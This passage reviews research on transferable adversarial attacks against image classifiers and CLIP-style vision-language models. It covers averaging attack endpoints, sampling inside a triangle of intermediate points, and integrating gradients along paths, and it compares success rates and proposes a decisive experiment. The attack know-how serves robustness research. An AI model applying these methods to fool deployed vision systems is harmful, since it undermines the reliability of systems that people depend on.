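Yang and colleagues also averaged the endpoints of ten VMI-FGSM runs on Inception-v3, each with slightly different settings. The individual endpoints fooled four adversarially trained networks on 37.5% to 38.6% of images, and the averaged points fooled them on 42.9%.

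Larger perturbations can't explain the better transfer, because averaging makes perturbations smaller. The paper reports that for DIM, the attack with random resizing, averaging raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure that rises as the average squared change falls, from 26.9 to 31.9 decibels. This corresponds to a drop in the typical change per pixel value from about 11.5/255 to 6.4/255. Success on the ten targets still rises from 25.7% to 37.3%.

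These figures also show how different the runs are. If ten perturbations have equal length and the cosine between any two is c, their average has √(0.1 + 0.9c) times that length. For DIM the ratio is about 0.56, so c is about 0.24 and two runs typically point about 76° apart. We can picture each perturbation as the sum of a part common to all runs and a part specific to its own run. The common part then makes up about 24% of one perturbation's squared length but 76% of the average's.

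If averaging works by cancelling the parts peculiar to each run, it should help most where runs differ most. The table shows this for four attacks on Inception-v3, again on ten targets.

| Attack | Length of the average, relative to one run | One run | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | 0.94 | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 0.82 | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| PGN | 0.68 | 54.5% | 61.9% |
| DIM | 0.56 | 25.7% | 37.3% |

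The other six attacks in the paper follow the trend less closely. PGN gained twice as much from averaging as MI-FGSM, even though it already searches for flat regions. This suggests that flatness is not the main reason averages transfer better. On Swin alone, averaging lowered PGN's success from 62.3% to 59.3%.

Another explanation for the gains, from Yang and colleagues, is that all the runs end in the same "error basin". They infer this from the runs' similar success rates and loss values on four target models. Similar losses are weak evidence of a shared basin, because the PGD restarts of Mądry and colleagues also ended at similar losses, yet the loss was lower at points between their endpoints.

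It is uncertain how far these results apply to pairs of PGD endpoints. MI-FGSM always starts from the clean image, so its runs differ only in their settings and numerical noise. Kim and colleagues instead start PGD from different random points, and they tested the straight segments between the resulting endpoints for connectivity but not for transfer.

### Sampling inside a triangle

Other attacks use intermediate points during the search for an adversarial example. In *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack*, Jia, Gao and colleagues (2024) attack models that match pictures with captions. Their surrogate and targets include two versions of CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors that can be compared. An attack succeeds if the correct match no longer ranks first in the retrieval results.

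At step i the attacker has the clean image x, the previous adversarial example a_{i−1} and the current one a_i. These form a triangle, and any point in it can be written as

s = λx + βa_{i−1} + γa_i, with λ + β + γ = 1.

The attacker samples five such points, computes a sign step from the gradient at each, and tries each step on the current example. The attacker then selects the point whose step most disrupts the match, averages gradients over resized copies of that point, and uses the result to move a_i.

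Jia and colleagues divided the triangle into six parts by the order of the three weights. Using ALBEF, another vision-language model, as the surrogate, they compared how well attacks transferred when the samples came from each part. Attacks transferred best when the samples were nearest the clean image and next nearest the previous example (λ > β > γ), and worst when the samples were nearest the previous example and next nearest the current one (β > γ > λ).

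The triangle is thin because, with steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, the two adversarial examples differ by at most 2/255 in any pixel value, while either can be 8/255 from the clean image. A sample's position therefore depends mostly on how much of the perturbation it keeps. Samples in the best part of the triangle give gradients at clearly weakened versions of the attack. RAP also takes its gradients where the attack is weaker, but it finds those points by searching.

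The table gives success rates for finding the right caption on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, with ALBEF as the surrogate. SGA samples only resized copies of the current example, while DRA, the group's earlier attack, samples the whole triangle.

| Target | SGA | DRA | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCL, similar in design to ALBEF | 87.9% | 91.6% | 96.4% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 36.7% | 46.3% | 55.6% |
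| CLIP with a convolutional network | 39.6% | 49.6% | 57.2% |

Where the image gradients are taken accounts for only part of the gain. The new attack also changes a word of the caption and compares images with texts in a reduced feature space. When only the weights that guide the choice of word were varied, the success rate on the transformer version of CLIP ranged from 51.5% to 55.7%.

Jia and colleagues also offer a theorem meant to show that the triangle weakens interactions between pixels. An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of changing two pixels and the sum of their separate effects. Earlier work found that perturbations with weaker interactions transfer better. As printed, the theorem's formulas are inconsistent. With β = 0 and γ = 1 the new method becomes SGA, but after two steps one formula gives 9A + 6B and the other 4A + 4B for the same perturbation, where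 A and B are averages computed from the gradient and Hessian. This leaves only the experiments as evidence for the triangle.

### Gradients along a line

Integrated gradients was developed to explain a classifier's output. The method averages the output's gradient along a straight line from a baseline image b, usually black, to the image x. It then multiplies the average for each pixel value by x_i − b_i. MIG, an attack by Ma and colleagues (2023), uses this product in place of the ordinary gradient and adds momentum. Most of the line is far outside the ε-ball because it runs through darkened copies of the image.

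In *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024) varied the line along which gradients are integrated. They used ResNet-18 as the surrogate and averaged attack success over 12 other models and defences.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| One line from a black image (MIG) | 50.8% |
| Six lines from arbitrary baselines | 13.6% |
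| One line from a baseline nowhere brighter than the image | 53.0% |
| Six such lines | 56.4% |
| Such lines for the image and for randomly transformed copies of it | 73.9% |

The collapse with arbitrary baselines results from multiplying the averaged gradient by x_i − b_i, so it is not evidence that the choice of path matters. Suppose the averaged gradient for a pixel value of 0.5 is +2, so the attacker should raise the value. If the baseline value is 0.8, the factor x_i − b_i is −0.3, the product is −0.6 and the attack lowers the value instead. With arbitrary baselines, success fell from 100% to 18.6% even on the surrogate. A baseline that is nowhere brighter than the image avoids the problem because no factor can be negative.

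The line itself seems to add little new information. Ren and colleagues compared gradients at ten points along it and found that neighbouring ones were very similar. The largest gain, 17.5 points, came with the version that also randomly resizes, pads and distorts the image. SIA, a transformation-based attack that uses no integrated gradients, reached 67.2% on the same targets.

*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* describes a newer attack that also takes gradients at other points before each step. It uses a series of look-ahead points around the current example, with fresh random noise for each. The paper's experiments cover untargeted and targeted attacks on nine networks.

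All these searches use other points only to choose the next step, and the attacker submits the last example. Gradients from those other points can lead to endpoints that transfer better. Only the averaging experiments test across models whether a point between two finished endpoints transfers better than either.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive test would use many pairs of converged PGD endpoints and submit one perturbation at a time. For each pair, it would compare both endpoints with the straight midpoint and with the curve's point at t = 0.5, separately on unseen images and on other models. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the difference between rates of 20% and 25% is below 2 points, so an advantage as large as the one on CIFAR-10 would be clear.

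One control would run PGD for longer from each endpoint, and another would restart PGD more times and keep the endpoint with the highest loss on the surrogate. Each would need to use the same number of gradients as the curve. If the curve uses auxiliary images, PGD must use them too. Scaling all perturbations to the same ℓ2 norm, as far as the perturbation budget allows, would remove the effect of size.

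To test whether flatness explains the advantage of intermediate points, a researcher would measure the largest drop in loss at several radii around each point, then compare points with similar loss on the surrogate. If flatness is the explanation, intermediate points should have smaller drops than endpoints, and most of their advantage should disappear when the drops are equal. If the advantage remains, it has another cause, such as the cancelling of parts specific to one run.
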